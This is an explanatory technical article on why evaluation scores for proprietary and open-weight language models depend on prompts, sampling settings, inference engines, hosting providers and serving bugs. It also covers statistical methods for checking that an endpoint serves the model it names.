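# Comparing proprietary and open-weight AI models with one evaluation harness

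## What is being compared, and what an evaluation harness does

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Its output depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training. Some developers publish the weights. Anyone can download these open-weight models, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, and run them, or pay a hosting company (a provider) to do so. Other developers keep the weights private and sell access over the internet, directly or through licensed hosts. These models, such as GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, are called proprietary.

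Companies, researchers and governments often have to choose between proprietary and open-weight models. They usually get evidence by running both through an evaluation harness, which is software that sends a fixed set of tests to a model, collects the answers and scores them. Readers can easily take the resulting pair of percentages as a fact about the two models, and some of the people who built harnesses wanted that. The Stanford team behind HELM, an early harness, wrote in a launch statement reproduced by BigDATAwire (2022): "Our object of evaluation is the language model, not a scenario-specific system."

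A harness sends a message to an address and gets text back. That text depends on the model, the software and hardware that serve it, and any safeguards the host has put around it. Here, "backend" means everything behind the address, treated as one replaceable unit, though documentation for some harnesses uses the word only for the code that connects the harness to a model. So the two percentages describe two backends, and how much we can infer from them about the models depends on what else differed.

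### One question, from dataset to score

GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice science test. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks on new models, used it to show how many decisions evaluators make in getting from a question to a score, even on a simple benchmark.

In the dataset, the item (one question or task) is a row containing the question, four options and the correct letter. The harness inserts the row into a prompt template, the fixed wording around every question. Epoch AI compared four of these templates and found that each was worded differently. The one in EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness ends with a request to think step by step. OpenAI's simple-evals also includes a request for step-by-step thinking and specifies the exact format of the response's last line. Groq's openbench uses nearly the same words as simple-evals but leaves out the request to think. In OpenAI's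 test code for gpt-oss, its open-weight model, the only request is for the letter.

Next, a provider adapter, the part of the harness written for one provider's interface, packs the prompt and settings into a request. It sends the request to an endpoint, which is one provider's network address for one model, with that provider's settings. Most providers accept Chat Completions, a request format that OpenAI introduced, so one adapter can reach many models. Using this shared format can lower a model's score, however. Epoch AI cites the developer MiniMax, which reports a 23-point difference between its own interface and Chat Completions on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents.

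A filter at the endpoint may stop a request before the model answers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Model Providers* guide describes how classifiers around the Claude 5 models can decline a request, and how an evaluator can have another Claude model answer it instead. The log records the switch, but someone who looks only at the final score will credit the original model with the other model's answers.

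If the request gets through, the server applies a chat template, which turns the conversation into a sequence of tokens. Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, each with its own number. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that every chat model works by continuing such a sequence. The template also inserts control tokens that mark who is speaking. According to Hugging Face, these control tokens differ between models, even between two that started from the same base.

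The inference engine, the program that runs the weights, now computes a score for every token that could come next and picks one. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ, the engine chooses it with probability exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. With two candidate tokens scoring 2 and 1, the engine chooses the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at *T* = 1 and 88% at *T* = 0.5. As *T* approaches 0, that share approaches 100%, and always choosing the highest-scoring token is called greedy decoding. Default temperatures also differ between harnesses. In Epoch AI's list, the default is 0 in lm-evaluation-harness for models behind an API (a provider's programming interface), 0.5 in simple-evals and openbench, and 1.0 in the gpt-oss code.

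There is a second way to put a multiple-choice question, and it needs no generated text at all. The logarithm of a token's probability is its log-probability, and adding these up over an answer's tokens gives the log-probability of the whole answer:

log P(answer | prompt) = Σₖ log p(tokenₖ | prompt, earlier tokens of the answer)

The harness computes this sum for each option and takes the option with the highest sum as the model's choice. EleutherAI's *Custom Model Backend* guide lists this calculation as one of three request types that a model connector must support, along with free generation and the probability of an entire text. But its *API Model Backend* guide restricts log-probability and multiple-choice tasks to completion endpoints, which continue raw text, and excludes chat endpoints. An evaluator can therefore run a test on a local open-weight model in a form that a chat-only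 proprietary model does not support, so two scores on the same benchmark may come from different procedures.

Most current models generate a long stretch of reasoning before they answer, and much of it is hidden in proprietary models. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. The customer pays for these tokens and they count towards the output limit, but OpenAI returns only a summary of the reasoning. If a model reaches the limit before it writes any visible text, the harness receives an empty answer, so OpenAI recommends initially reserving at least 25,000 tokens. Epoch AI found that the larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 on GPQA Diamond. The same limit can also allow two models somewhat different amounts of text, because each model splits text into tokens differently. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* mention that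 Claude Haiku 5.5 produces more tokens for the same text than Haiku 4.5 did.

The harness then finds the answer in the text and marks it. For GPQA Diamond, it usually searches for a pattern such as "Answer: C", and a reply without the pattern scores zero. For this reason, Epoch AI recorded 15% for Yi-34B-Chat, though blind guessing yields 25%. Other benchmarks use software tests to score code, or an LLM judge (a language model that grades the output) to score free text. By default, Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's harness, uses the model under evaluation as the judge of its own answers, so in a comparison each backend has a different judge unless the evaluator names one for both.

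The score is the average over all items, so each of GPQA Diamond's 198 items is worth about half a percentage point. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs of a single set-up varied about as much. Older models may have been more sensitive to these settings, or their developers' methods may have differed more from everyone else's. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic reported 65%, while Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%, plus or minus 3 percentage points. Epoch AI attributed the gap to settings but could not identify which ones, because developers often don't report the prompt and temperature they used.

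### The harnesses and what their common interface hides

The lm-evaluation-harness comes from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. EleutherAI emphasises the harness's public prompts, which let different papers report comparable numbers. The harness also powered Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* measures efficiency, bias and toxicity as well as accuracy, and saves every request and response of a run. According to CRFM's HELM page, the project went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. *Inspect*, which the UK AI Security Institute develops with Meridian Labs, builds each test from a dataset, a solver that produces the answer and a scorer. The solver can be a single call to a model or a full agent with tools. Inspect comes with over 200 ready-made evaluations. Groq publishes openbench and also hosts open-weight models.

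These harnesses all let a user switch models by changing the model's name and leaving the other settings alone, but those settings do not mean the same thing to every provider. The clearest example is reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it answers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Reasoning* page documents how Inspect translates one scale of effort words into each provider's own scale.

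| Model | Evaluator asks for "low" | "medium" | "max" | Nothing set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | low | medium | max | medium |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | low | medium | max | medium |
| Gemini 4 Argon | low | medium | high | medium |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | low, which DeepSeek currently runs as high | high | max | high |
| GLM-5.3 on Fireworks | low | medium | max | max |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | high | high | high | no reasoning |

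By default, GPT-6 Sol uses medium reasoning effort, while the open-weight GLM-5.3 uses its maximum. Setting both to medium removes that mismatch but doesn't make their effort equal, because each developer defines "medium" for its own models. The meaning can also vary between models from the same developer. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, the level is an upper limit, and they may not reason at all on a prompt that looks easy.

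Other settings never reach the model. Anthropic's interface now rejects temperature, and OpenAI's does so while a model is reasoning; Inspect drops the setting and logs a warning, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Using Models* guide. Some intermediaries give no warning. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, ignores temperature for Claude Sonnet 5 and lets the request succeed. Until 22 June 2026 it also ignored the effort setting for Claude 4.6 and newer models. Anyone who tested one of those models there at low, medium and high effort would have run the same test three times, and might well have concluded that effort makes no difference. *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems* (Arora, Avaiya and colleagues, 2026) describes AuditKIT, a newer harness that records when a remote server may have ignored certain request fields and caps the affected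 scores.

### Three kinds of access

How much of this an evaluator can check depends on who runs the model.

| | Proprietary API | Open-weight model on a third-party host | Open-weight model the evaluator hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Private | Public, but the host chooses which copy to run | The evaluator holds the files |
| Chat template | Out of sight | The host's choice | Open to reading and editing |
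| Temperature and similar settings | Often rejected | Varies by host | Full control |
| Log-probabilities | Often unavailable | Varies by host | Available |
| Reasoning text | Usually a summary or nothing | Complete, where model and host support it | Complete |
| Reasoning effort | Named levels that the developer defines | The host may accept fewer levels | Whatever the model supports, sometimes only on or off |
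| Engine, hardware, numerical precision | Undisclosed | The host decides and may not disclose | The evaluator decides |
| Safeguards around the model | The host's, sometimes adjustable | Whatever the host adds | Only what the evaluator adds |
| Repeating the test later | Only until the developer retires the model | While some host still offers it | As long as the files exist |

An open-weight model can in principle be inspected, but an evaluator who rents it from a host (the middle column) sees little more than a customer of a proprietary model does, and hosts make serving mistakes that can change a score. A proprietary model can also have more than one backend. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 through its own API and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and an older computer-use tool that still works on Amazon Bedrock produces an error on the other platforms.

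Self-hosting gives evaluators the most control, but it also comes with defaults. For example, vLLM, a widely used inference engine, applies the sampling values recommended by the model's developer unless the user turns them off. Evaluators can hide a self-hosted model's reasoning or cap its output to match what a proprietary API allows, but only the developer of a proprietary model can reveal its hidden reasoning or raise its output limit. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* shows that users can read the raw reasoning of the company's open-weight model but not that of its hosted models.

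### The tests that recur

A few benchmarks turn up again and again in comparisons of this sort:

- GPQA Diamond: graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.
- GSM8K: grade-school arithmetic word problems with a single number as the answer.
- SWE-bench Verified: 500 real bug reports and requests from GitHub, where the model must change the code so that the project's tests pass.
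- Humanity's Last Exam: about 2,500 questions that specialists in many academic fields wrote to be as hard as possible for AI.
- BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard: requests that call for the right software function with the right arguments, or for no function at all.

### Interchangeable for what?

Whether one backend can replace another depends on the role. Backend B is substitutable for backend A in a given role if, with that role's inputs and settings, the results that matter differ by no more than the user will accept. This largest acceptable difference is the equivalence margin. The user has to set it before testing, because otherwise the results will influence the choice.

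Suppose model A gets 99% of individual steps right and model B 98%. Many offices would not care about this difference when summarising letters, where each letter is one step and a clerk reads the result. But an agent, a model working inside software (a scaffold) that gives it tools and a loop in which to act, may take fifty steps to finish one task. If any error ruins the task and errors are independent, A finishes 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61% of its tasks and B 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%. Real agents recover from some of their mistakes, so these figures are too low, but a difference too small to notice in one role can be decisive in another.

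Arora and colleagues found a similar pattern with two sizes of one open-weight model, Qwen2.5 with 7 and with 14 billion parameters. On 100 BFCL questions that needed a single function call, both got 98 entirely right. On 100 questions that none of the available functions could answer, the smaller model correctly made no call 59 times and the larger one 71 times. The uncertainty intervals overlap, so the second result is only suggestive. These results give a company whose every request needs a function call little reason to pay for the larger model, but a company that accepts any request from the public should at least test further.

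It also matters whether a difference between two backends is a capability gap or a behavioural gap. A capability gap is a difference in what they can do at their best. For example, one repairs a bug from SWE-bench Verified and the other fails every time, even with the best prompt and tools anyone has found for it. A behavioural gap is a difference in what they tend to do, whatever their ability, and it can look just like a capability gap. Arora and colleagues asked models to label 100 sentences by sentiment and accepted only a near-exact match to the label. Llama-3.1-8B scored 93% and the older Llama-2-13B scored 58%. When they extracted the labels from the same outputs, the older model's score rose to 91%. It could do the task nearly as well, but it often did not give its answer in the required form. The 35-point gap would barely matter to a person reading the replies, but it would matter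 to a program that accepts only the bare label.

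## Why the same weights give different results on different servers

Providers that host the same open-weight model start from the same published file, but their endpoints can score very differently. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes an early case. Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks models and hosting services, tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at high reasoning effort on the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, 32 times at each provider. The median score was 93.3% at six providers, 80% at Microsoft Azure, and 36.7% at CompactifAI, which sells compressed versions of open-weight models.

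Some differences come from the arithmetic, which can give slightly different results on a busy server than on an idle one. Others come from how the host sets up the model.

### Rounding errors and the first different token

Computers keep a fixed number of significant digits and round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Double precision, a common format in scientific computing, keeps about 16 digits:

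(10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ = 0

(10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1

In the first line, the 1 disappears because 10¹⁶ + 1 needs 17 digits, more than the format can hold. Language models mostly run in 16-bit or smaller formats, which keep two or three digits, and they perform billions of additions to produce one token. Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025).

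The same weights can give different results because a server processes requests from several users together, in batches of varying size. A GPU, the kind of chip that runs most models, splits a long sum among its cores and then combines the parts. It splits the sum differently for a small batch than for a large one, which can change the result. Users cannot see how busy the server is, so to them the results seem to vary for no reason. Engineers often attribute the variation to cores finishing in an unpredictable order, but Horace He showed that this is mostly wrong for language models: a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets the same result to the last bit.

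These errors are tiny and only matter when two tokens are nearly tied. Suppose that under greedy decoding the best token leads the runner-up by a margin δ, and that a second server's rounding shifts their scores by e₁ and e₂. The second server picks the runner-up if e₂ − e₁ > δ. From then on the two servers are continuing different texts, so every later token can differ. Long answers are therefore much more likely to differ than short ones. If each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping, about 37% of 1,000-token answers will be identical on both servers, but only about one in 22,000 answers of 10,000 tokens will be.

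Horace He sent the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the same request, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". He then rewrote the GPU routines so that they add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out the same. The new routines are slower, which gives most commercial hosts a reason not to use them. In a separate test with a smaller model, they increased the time for one job from 26 seconds to 42, even after some optimisation.

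Queens is in New York City, so that change would not lower a score on any test, but other changes do. *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* (Atıl, Aykent and colleagues, 2025) reports running five hosted models ten times on eight tasks, with settings that should have removed all randomness. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs. An evaluator who finds a gap between two endpoints should therefore check how much each endpoint's own results vary between runs.

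### What the host can change

Quantization means storing a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory and time. The 4-bit format FP4 can represent only eight magnitudes (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6), each with a plus or minus sign. Neighbouring weights share a scale factor that multiplies these values. With a scale of 0.1, a weight of 0.37 becomes 0.4, and a weight of 0.24 becomes 0.2. These rounding errors are the same for every request, unlike the errors from batching.

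Hosts sell copies of a model with different quantization under the same name. Artificial Analysis listed 17 providers for the open-weight model GLM-5.2, including DeepInfra, which offered an FP4 version at $0.37 per million tokens, and GMI, which offered an 8-bit version at $0.59. But a low-precision label doesn't always mean the host has degraded the model. OpenAI published most of gpt-oss-120b's weights in a 4-bit format, so a 4-bit copy of that model can be the original.

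Servers can also differ in the text they put around the question. A host may use an outdated chat template, or its inference engine may add its own control tokens. Tool calls also depend on a parser. The model writes a call as text, in a notation it learned in training, and the parser converts it into the structured field that the harness reads. If the parser expects a different notation, the call may remain in the ordinary text, and the harness then records that the model called no tool. According to Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*, the company had to run its own copy of the model Muse Spark Open with a fix to the engine's parser.

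Finally, a host can cap output length or ignore a setting in the request. Azure scored 80% on AIME because its servers ran an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning effort setting, so requests for high effort ran at medium. Azure updated the software within days, and Willison reported that its score then rose to 93.3%.

### Misconfiguration or arithmetic?

Commercial endpoints differ in many of these ways at once. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) isolates one of them, the inference engine, which it calls the "backend". The researchers ran everything on their own hardware and compared five engines (vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama) with a reference, Hugging Face's transformers library. They tested five open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on four benchmarks. All runs used greedy decoding, 16-bit weights, the same type of GPU and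 one request at a time, and the researchers applied the chat template themselves.

The table gives part of what Pape and colleagues found, as percentages of correct answers.

| Model and test | transformers | llama.cpp | LMDeploy | Ollama | SGLang | vLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 7B, GSM8K | 78.5 | 78.2 | 73.5 | 61.9 | 78.2 | 78.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 84.2 | 84.2 | 84.5 | 74.3 | 84.2 | 83.9 |
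| Qwen3 4B, GSM8K | 90.8 | 90.5 | 90.5 | 90.8 | 90.5 | 90.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 7B, GPQA Diamond | 33.3 | 31.8 | 35.9 | 27.3 | 31.3 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 4B, GPQA Diamond | 35.9 | 38.9 | 35.4 | 37.9 | 34.9 | 34.8 |

The largest spread is in the first row, where the DeepSeek model lost 16.6 points on Ollama. Ollama's answers differed from the reference's on 27.37% of the questions, more than 360 out of 1,319. This rate is larger than the gap in scores because it also counts answers that changed from wrong to right or from one wrong answer to another.

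Pape and colleagues traced much of Ollama's loss to two defaults, one of which adds an extra control token. The templates for the Llama and DeepSeek models already contain a token that marks the start of the text, and Ollama put another in front of it, even when set to leave prompts untouched. Removing the extra token raised Llama's GSM8K score by 8.34 points and DeepSeek's by 7.35. LMDeploy also added a token for DeepSeek, which lowered the model's score by 4.70 points. Users who let Ollama apply its own template may never have this problem.

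The other default was a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes the engine less likely to choose a token that has already appeared. In its usual form, the penalty divides a positive token score by 1.1, so a score of 20 drops to about 18.2, below that of a token scoring 19. A model working through an arithmetic problem has to repeat the numbers in it. When the researchers switched the penalty off, DeepSeek gained 11.67 points on GSM8K and Llama gained 1.67.

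They tested these fixes one at a time. DeepSeek's two gains add up to 19 points, more than the whole gap, so they probably overlap, and the results don't show what Ollama would score with both fixes. On the engines that had neither fault (transformers, llama.cpp, SGLang and vLLM), DeepSeek's GSM8K scores are within 0.3 points of each other, and LMDeploy scores about the same once its extra token is removed. So nearly all of the 16.6-point spread seems to come from misconfiguration that can be corrected.

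On GPQA Diamond, Qwen3 4B's results range from 34.8% to 38.9%, a difference of about eight questions out of 198. The model's template has no start token, and switching off the penalty did not change its score, so the spread here seems to come from numerical drift, meaning small differences in the arithmetic.

Some of the drift comes from prefix caching, in which an engine saves its work on the start of a prompt and reuses it. This splits the prompt into pieces, which changes the order of the additions. Turning caching off raised DeepSeek's GPQA Diamond score by 3.54 points on Ollama and lowered it by 0.51 on llama.cpp. Drift also comes from how engines break exact ties between tokens. The reference always picks the token with the lowest ID, while LMDeploy picks whichever one its parallel search returns. Making LMDeploy follow the reference's rule lowered DeepSeek's score by 3.54 points. None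 of the numerical changes consistently raised or lowered scores.

In a comparison of models, drift acts much like random noise, but repeating the test on the same engine may not reveal it. On GSM8K and GPQA Diamond, most engines gave the same score in all twelve runs. An evaluator who used only one of those engines would have seen no variation and could easily have concluded that a four-point gap between two models was reliable.

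Changing the engine usually didn't change which model won. In 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark, the five models kept the order they had on the reference. The exception was GPQA Diamond on LMDeploy, where DeepSeek overtook Qwen3 4B by a single question. But most of these models have scores that are far apart, as Pape and colleagues point out, and people choosing between two models are often comparing close scores.

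The engine also affected safety on JailbreakBench, a set of prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The success rate of attacks on the DeepSeek model varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines, while nearly all attacks on Llama failed on every engine. The researchers did not repeat this test with Ollama's defaults corrected, so the cause could be misconfiguration, drift or both. In a follow-up on a different type of GPU, GSM8K scores differed by up to 17.2 points between engines, but Ollama came last again, so this result mainly confirms the effect of the defaults.

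Readers of published results often can't check for any of this. Pape and colleagues used a language model to search conference papers from 2023 to 2025 and found 2,257 that ran open-weight models and offered no code. Only 36% of these named the engine.

### Commercial endpoints against a reference

Evaluators who rent from a host can't control the conditions this tightly. On 4 August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the Endpoint Accuracy Index, which measures how much of a model's accuracy each host preserves. For each model, the company runs the official weights on its own hardware with the developer's recommended settings. This reference deployment and every commercial endpoint then take the same three tests:

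- 500 tasks from BFCL, the function-calling benchmark, run 3 times
- 250 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, run 10 times
- 25 questions about long documents, each with around 100,000 tokens of input, originally run 10 times and now 25

The tests favour hard items, since easy ones would not separate the endpoints. If an endpoint scores *a*ᵢ on test *i* and the reference scores *r*ᵢ, then

Index = (100 / 3) × (*a*₁/*r*₁ + *a*₂/*r*₂ + *a*₃/*r*₃)

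A result of 100 means the endpoint matches the reference on average. Artificial Analysis considers an endpoint at parity if the 95% confidence interval, which covers the uncertainty in both sets of runs, includes 100. Parity means only that the test found no difference, and a noisy endpoint can reach it because its interval is wide.

For GLM-5.2, the main problem was output limits. Some hosts cut the model off before it had finished reasoning, and the most restrictive endpoints scored half the reference score or less on Humanity's Last Exam. The index uses the longest output each endpoint allows, so an evaluator could not have fixed this by requesting longer outputs.

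For gpt-oss-120b, the biggest difference was in tool calls. Some endpoints scored 22% on the BFCL tasks, against 37% for the reference. Artificial Analysis attributes this to the way providers parse and format the calls. Such an endpoint gets only 59% of the reference's score on tool calls, but its index is still 86 if it matches the reference on the other two tests, so a company building an agent should look at the separate scores. Some endpoints also produced far fewer reasoning tokens than others at the same effort setting.

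Most endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about the same as the reference, and DeepSeek's own scored slightly higher. These results are for the April 2026 weights, which Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0424 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* now marks as deprecated in favour of a newer release. Even so, they show that several hosts can serve a large open-weight model about as well as a carefully configured copy.

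Such figures go out of date quickly. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (high) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern* listed scores for gpt-oss-120b from 70% of the reference at Cloudflare to 101% at Amazon Bedrock. By late October, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* no longer listed Cloudflare, and scores ranged from 78% at Google Vertex to 104% at Amazon Bedrock.

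Google rose from 72% to 78% between the two snapshots, and Cerebras from 87% to 92%. Changes to the test probably explain part of the increase, though some hosts may also have fixed their servers. Of the twelve providers in both snapshots, eleven scored higher in the second, including several that were already close to 100%. In the meantime, Artificial Analysis had corrected the answers to two of the 25 long-document questions, updated the LLM judge and increased the number of repeats.

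### When the harness scores a broken connection

Epoch AI compared providers with a simpler method and found a wider range of faults. It ran several open-weight models on GPQA Diamond four times at each provider and found differences between providers for every model. It tried each request up to three times and scored it as a wrong answer if every attempt failed. The table lists the main faults it found.

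| Fault | Where it occurred |
|---|---|
| The provider refuses requests because there are too many | Six providers, mainly with GLM-4.6 |
| The answer is empty or breaks off before the limit | AtlasCloud, Mancer, Fireworks through OpenRouter |
| The real output limit is lower than the advertised one | SiliconFlow, Friendli, Cerebras |
| The output limit is too low for the test | Novita, SiliconFlow and Cerebras, with gpt-oss-120b |
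| The reasoning-effort setting gets lost | Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter |

Epoch AI left out providers whose limits were too low for the test. On Bedrock, gpt-oss-120b performed the same at low, medium and high effort. A few requests timed out after ten minutes, and occasionally a model repeated itself until it hit the limit.

Refused requests are a problem for customers, but they don't show how good the other answers are. Epoch AI's rule gives failed requests no credit, so a model that answers 80% of questions correctly scores 0.95 × 80% = 76% if 5% of requests fail. Epoch AI used this rule in its comparison to show how providers complicate benchmarking. For its regular results, it normally reruns a test until no errors remain. When Artificial Analysis has several runs from the same day, it uses the one with the fewest errors. The same endpoint can therefore look worse in one comparison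 than in the other.

Epoch AI also found that providers served GLM-4.6, then a new model, noticeably less well than the established Qwen3. People most want benchmark results in the first days after a release, when a new open-weight model may seem to fall short of its developer's claims only because hosts haven't got it working properly yet.

A harness can only retry a failed request if it detects the failure. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied hosted open-weight models from October to December 2025 and found that some providers reported success but sent an empty reply, or put an error message where the answer should have been. A harness that checks only the success code will mark the item wrong and report no technical problem. Evaluators can catch many of these cases by searching the logs for empty and very short answers before they look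 at the scores.

Li and colleagues also tested whether 18 providers supported two common request formats. On average, 12.2 providers per model supported OpenAI's format and only 3.6 supported Anthropic's, so a harness's request format can determine which hosts it can test. Hosts also differed in context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. A smaller window doesn't affect short questions, but a long document may not fit. Several of the researchers work for a company that routes requests between providers, which benefits if customers think the choice of provider matters. The study did not measure answer quality.

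### Serving faults at proprietary providers

Proprietary models can have the same kinds of fault, but outsiders depend largely on the developer to explain what went wrong. In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the problem as resolved on 17 September. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, also from Anthropic, attributes the problem to three separate bugs.

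From 5 August, Anthropic's system mistakenly sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a much longer context window. A routine change on 29 August increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got many bad answers while others noticed nothing. The share was much lower on other hosts, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Two evaluators who tested Sonnet 4 through different hosts that week were therefore using slightly different backends.

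Anthropic introduced the second bug on 25 August by misconfiguring some of its servers. The error occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers.

The third bug was in the step that picks the next token. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and a compiler error sometimes made it miss the most probable one. This happened only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. A workaround had hidden the error until August, when Anthropic removed the workaround because it thought it had fixed the cause.

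Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting. The company says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. This kind of fault also has little effect on average scores. If misrouted requests score 10 points lower, misrouting 0.8% of requests lowers the overall score by 0.08 points. Misrouting 16% lowers it by 1.6 points, or about three questions on a 198-question test. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said that it would run evaluations continuously on its production servers. It also said that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load, which some users suspect AI companies of doing, but outsiders have no direct way to check this.

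Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about Claude in spring 2026 to changes in the company's coding agent and related products. Anthropic had lowered the agent's default reasoning effort from high to medium. A bug then repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, and a new instruction to keep responses short reduced scores by 3% on one evaluation. The API was unaffected, so a harness that called the model directly would not have detected the decline in the product.

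A user who doubts an endpoint's results can build a reference deployment if the model is open-weight, but only Anthropic and its licensed hosts could do that for Sonnet 4. Customers could only compare the endpoint's results with its earlier ones or with another host's, and neither comparison would reveal a fault that had been present on every host from the start.

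## Testing whether an endpoint serves the model it names

Anyone who runs or rents a copy of a model can check it by repeating a test and comparing the score with the one the developer published. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this when it compares open-weight models with proprietary ones. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights, ran an 8-bit copy on its own servers with Z.ai's recommended settings, and reproduced the scores Z.ai had reported for GPQA Diamond and the 2026 AIME. It chose the 8-bit copy because Z.ai seems to serve that version to customers. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) reproduced only the GPQA Diamond score.

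Matching scores rule out gross errors, such as a badly broken chat template, but smaller faults can go undetected. CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 2 points. An endpoint would therefore look normal if a fault lowered its score by 2 points, or if it passed one request in ten to a cheaper model scoring 20 points lower. Neither test involves tool calls, so a parser fault like the one that hurt gpt-oss-120b on some hosts would leave both scores unchanged. The result also applies only to CAISI's own servers. CAISI warns that Z.ai's API or a third-party host might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

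### Comparing answers instead of scores

A benchmark reduces each answer to right or wrong. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared the text itself. At temperatures above 0, a model can answer the same prompt in many ways, each with its own probability. Call these probabilities P for the reference deployment and Q for the endpoint. The hypothesis under test is

H₀: P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every answer y to every test prompt x

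and the alternative, H₁, is that P and Q differ somewhere. The auditor never sees P or Q, only a sample of answers from each, so this is what statisticians call a two-sample test.

Gao and colleagues measure the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a kernel k, a function that gives the similarity of two answers:

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2 E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are two answers from the reference, q and q′ are two answers from the endpoint, all to the same prompt, and E means the average over many draws. If P and Q are the same, all three averages are equal and the MMD is 0. If they differ, answers from the same source tend to resemble each other more than answers from different sources, and the MMD is positive. The kernel that worked best in the team's trials counts the positions at which two answers have the same token, and is related to the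 Hamming distance.

With N answers from each source, the estimate is

[Σ k(pᵢ, pⱼ) + Σ k(qᵢ, qⱼ)] / (N(N − 1)) − 2 Σ k(pᵢ, qⱼ) / N²

The first two sums run over pairs of different answers from one source, counting each pair in both orders. The last sum runs over all pairs with one answer from each source.

Suppose an auditor sends one prompt twice to each source. The reference returns "a b c" and "a b d", and the API returns "a x c" and "a x d". The two reference answers match in two positions, and so do the two API answers. Each pair is counted in both orders, so the first part is (4 + 4) / 2 = 4. The four mixed pairs have 2, 1, 1 and 2 matches, for a total of 6, so the second part is 2 × 6 / 4 = 3. The estimate is 4 − 3 = 1.

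To judge whether 1 is large, the auditor can pool the four answers, split them into two pairs in every possible way and recompute the estimate each time. The three possible splits give 1, 1 and −2. Two of these values are as high as the real one, so four answers are too few to give evidence of a difference here, even though the middle token never agreed.

Gao and colleagues first tried the method on differences they had created themselves. They had five open-weight models continue 25 Wikipedia snippets, and compared the full-precision versions with copies they had quantized or watermarked (changed so that software can later recognise the model's text). With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, of 77.4%. It was much worse at detecting copies in fp16, a 16-bit format, when the reference used 32 bits. This does little harm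 in practice, since 16 bits is a normal precision for serving a model.

In summer 2024, "Model Equality Testing" tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models, accepting either a 32-bit or a 16-bit copy as correct, and flagged 11. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and all of Together AI's passed. Percy Liang, a coauthor, co-founded Together AI, but the paper states that no provider, including Together AI, heard of the research before publication. The output of Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from that of Meta's weights about as much as the output of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. But Perplexity's answers to the same prompt were also unusually similar to each other, which a host can cause just by changing the sampling settings, so even a large difference does not prove that a provider has swapped the model.

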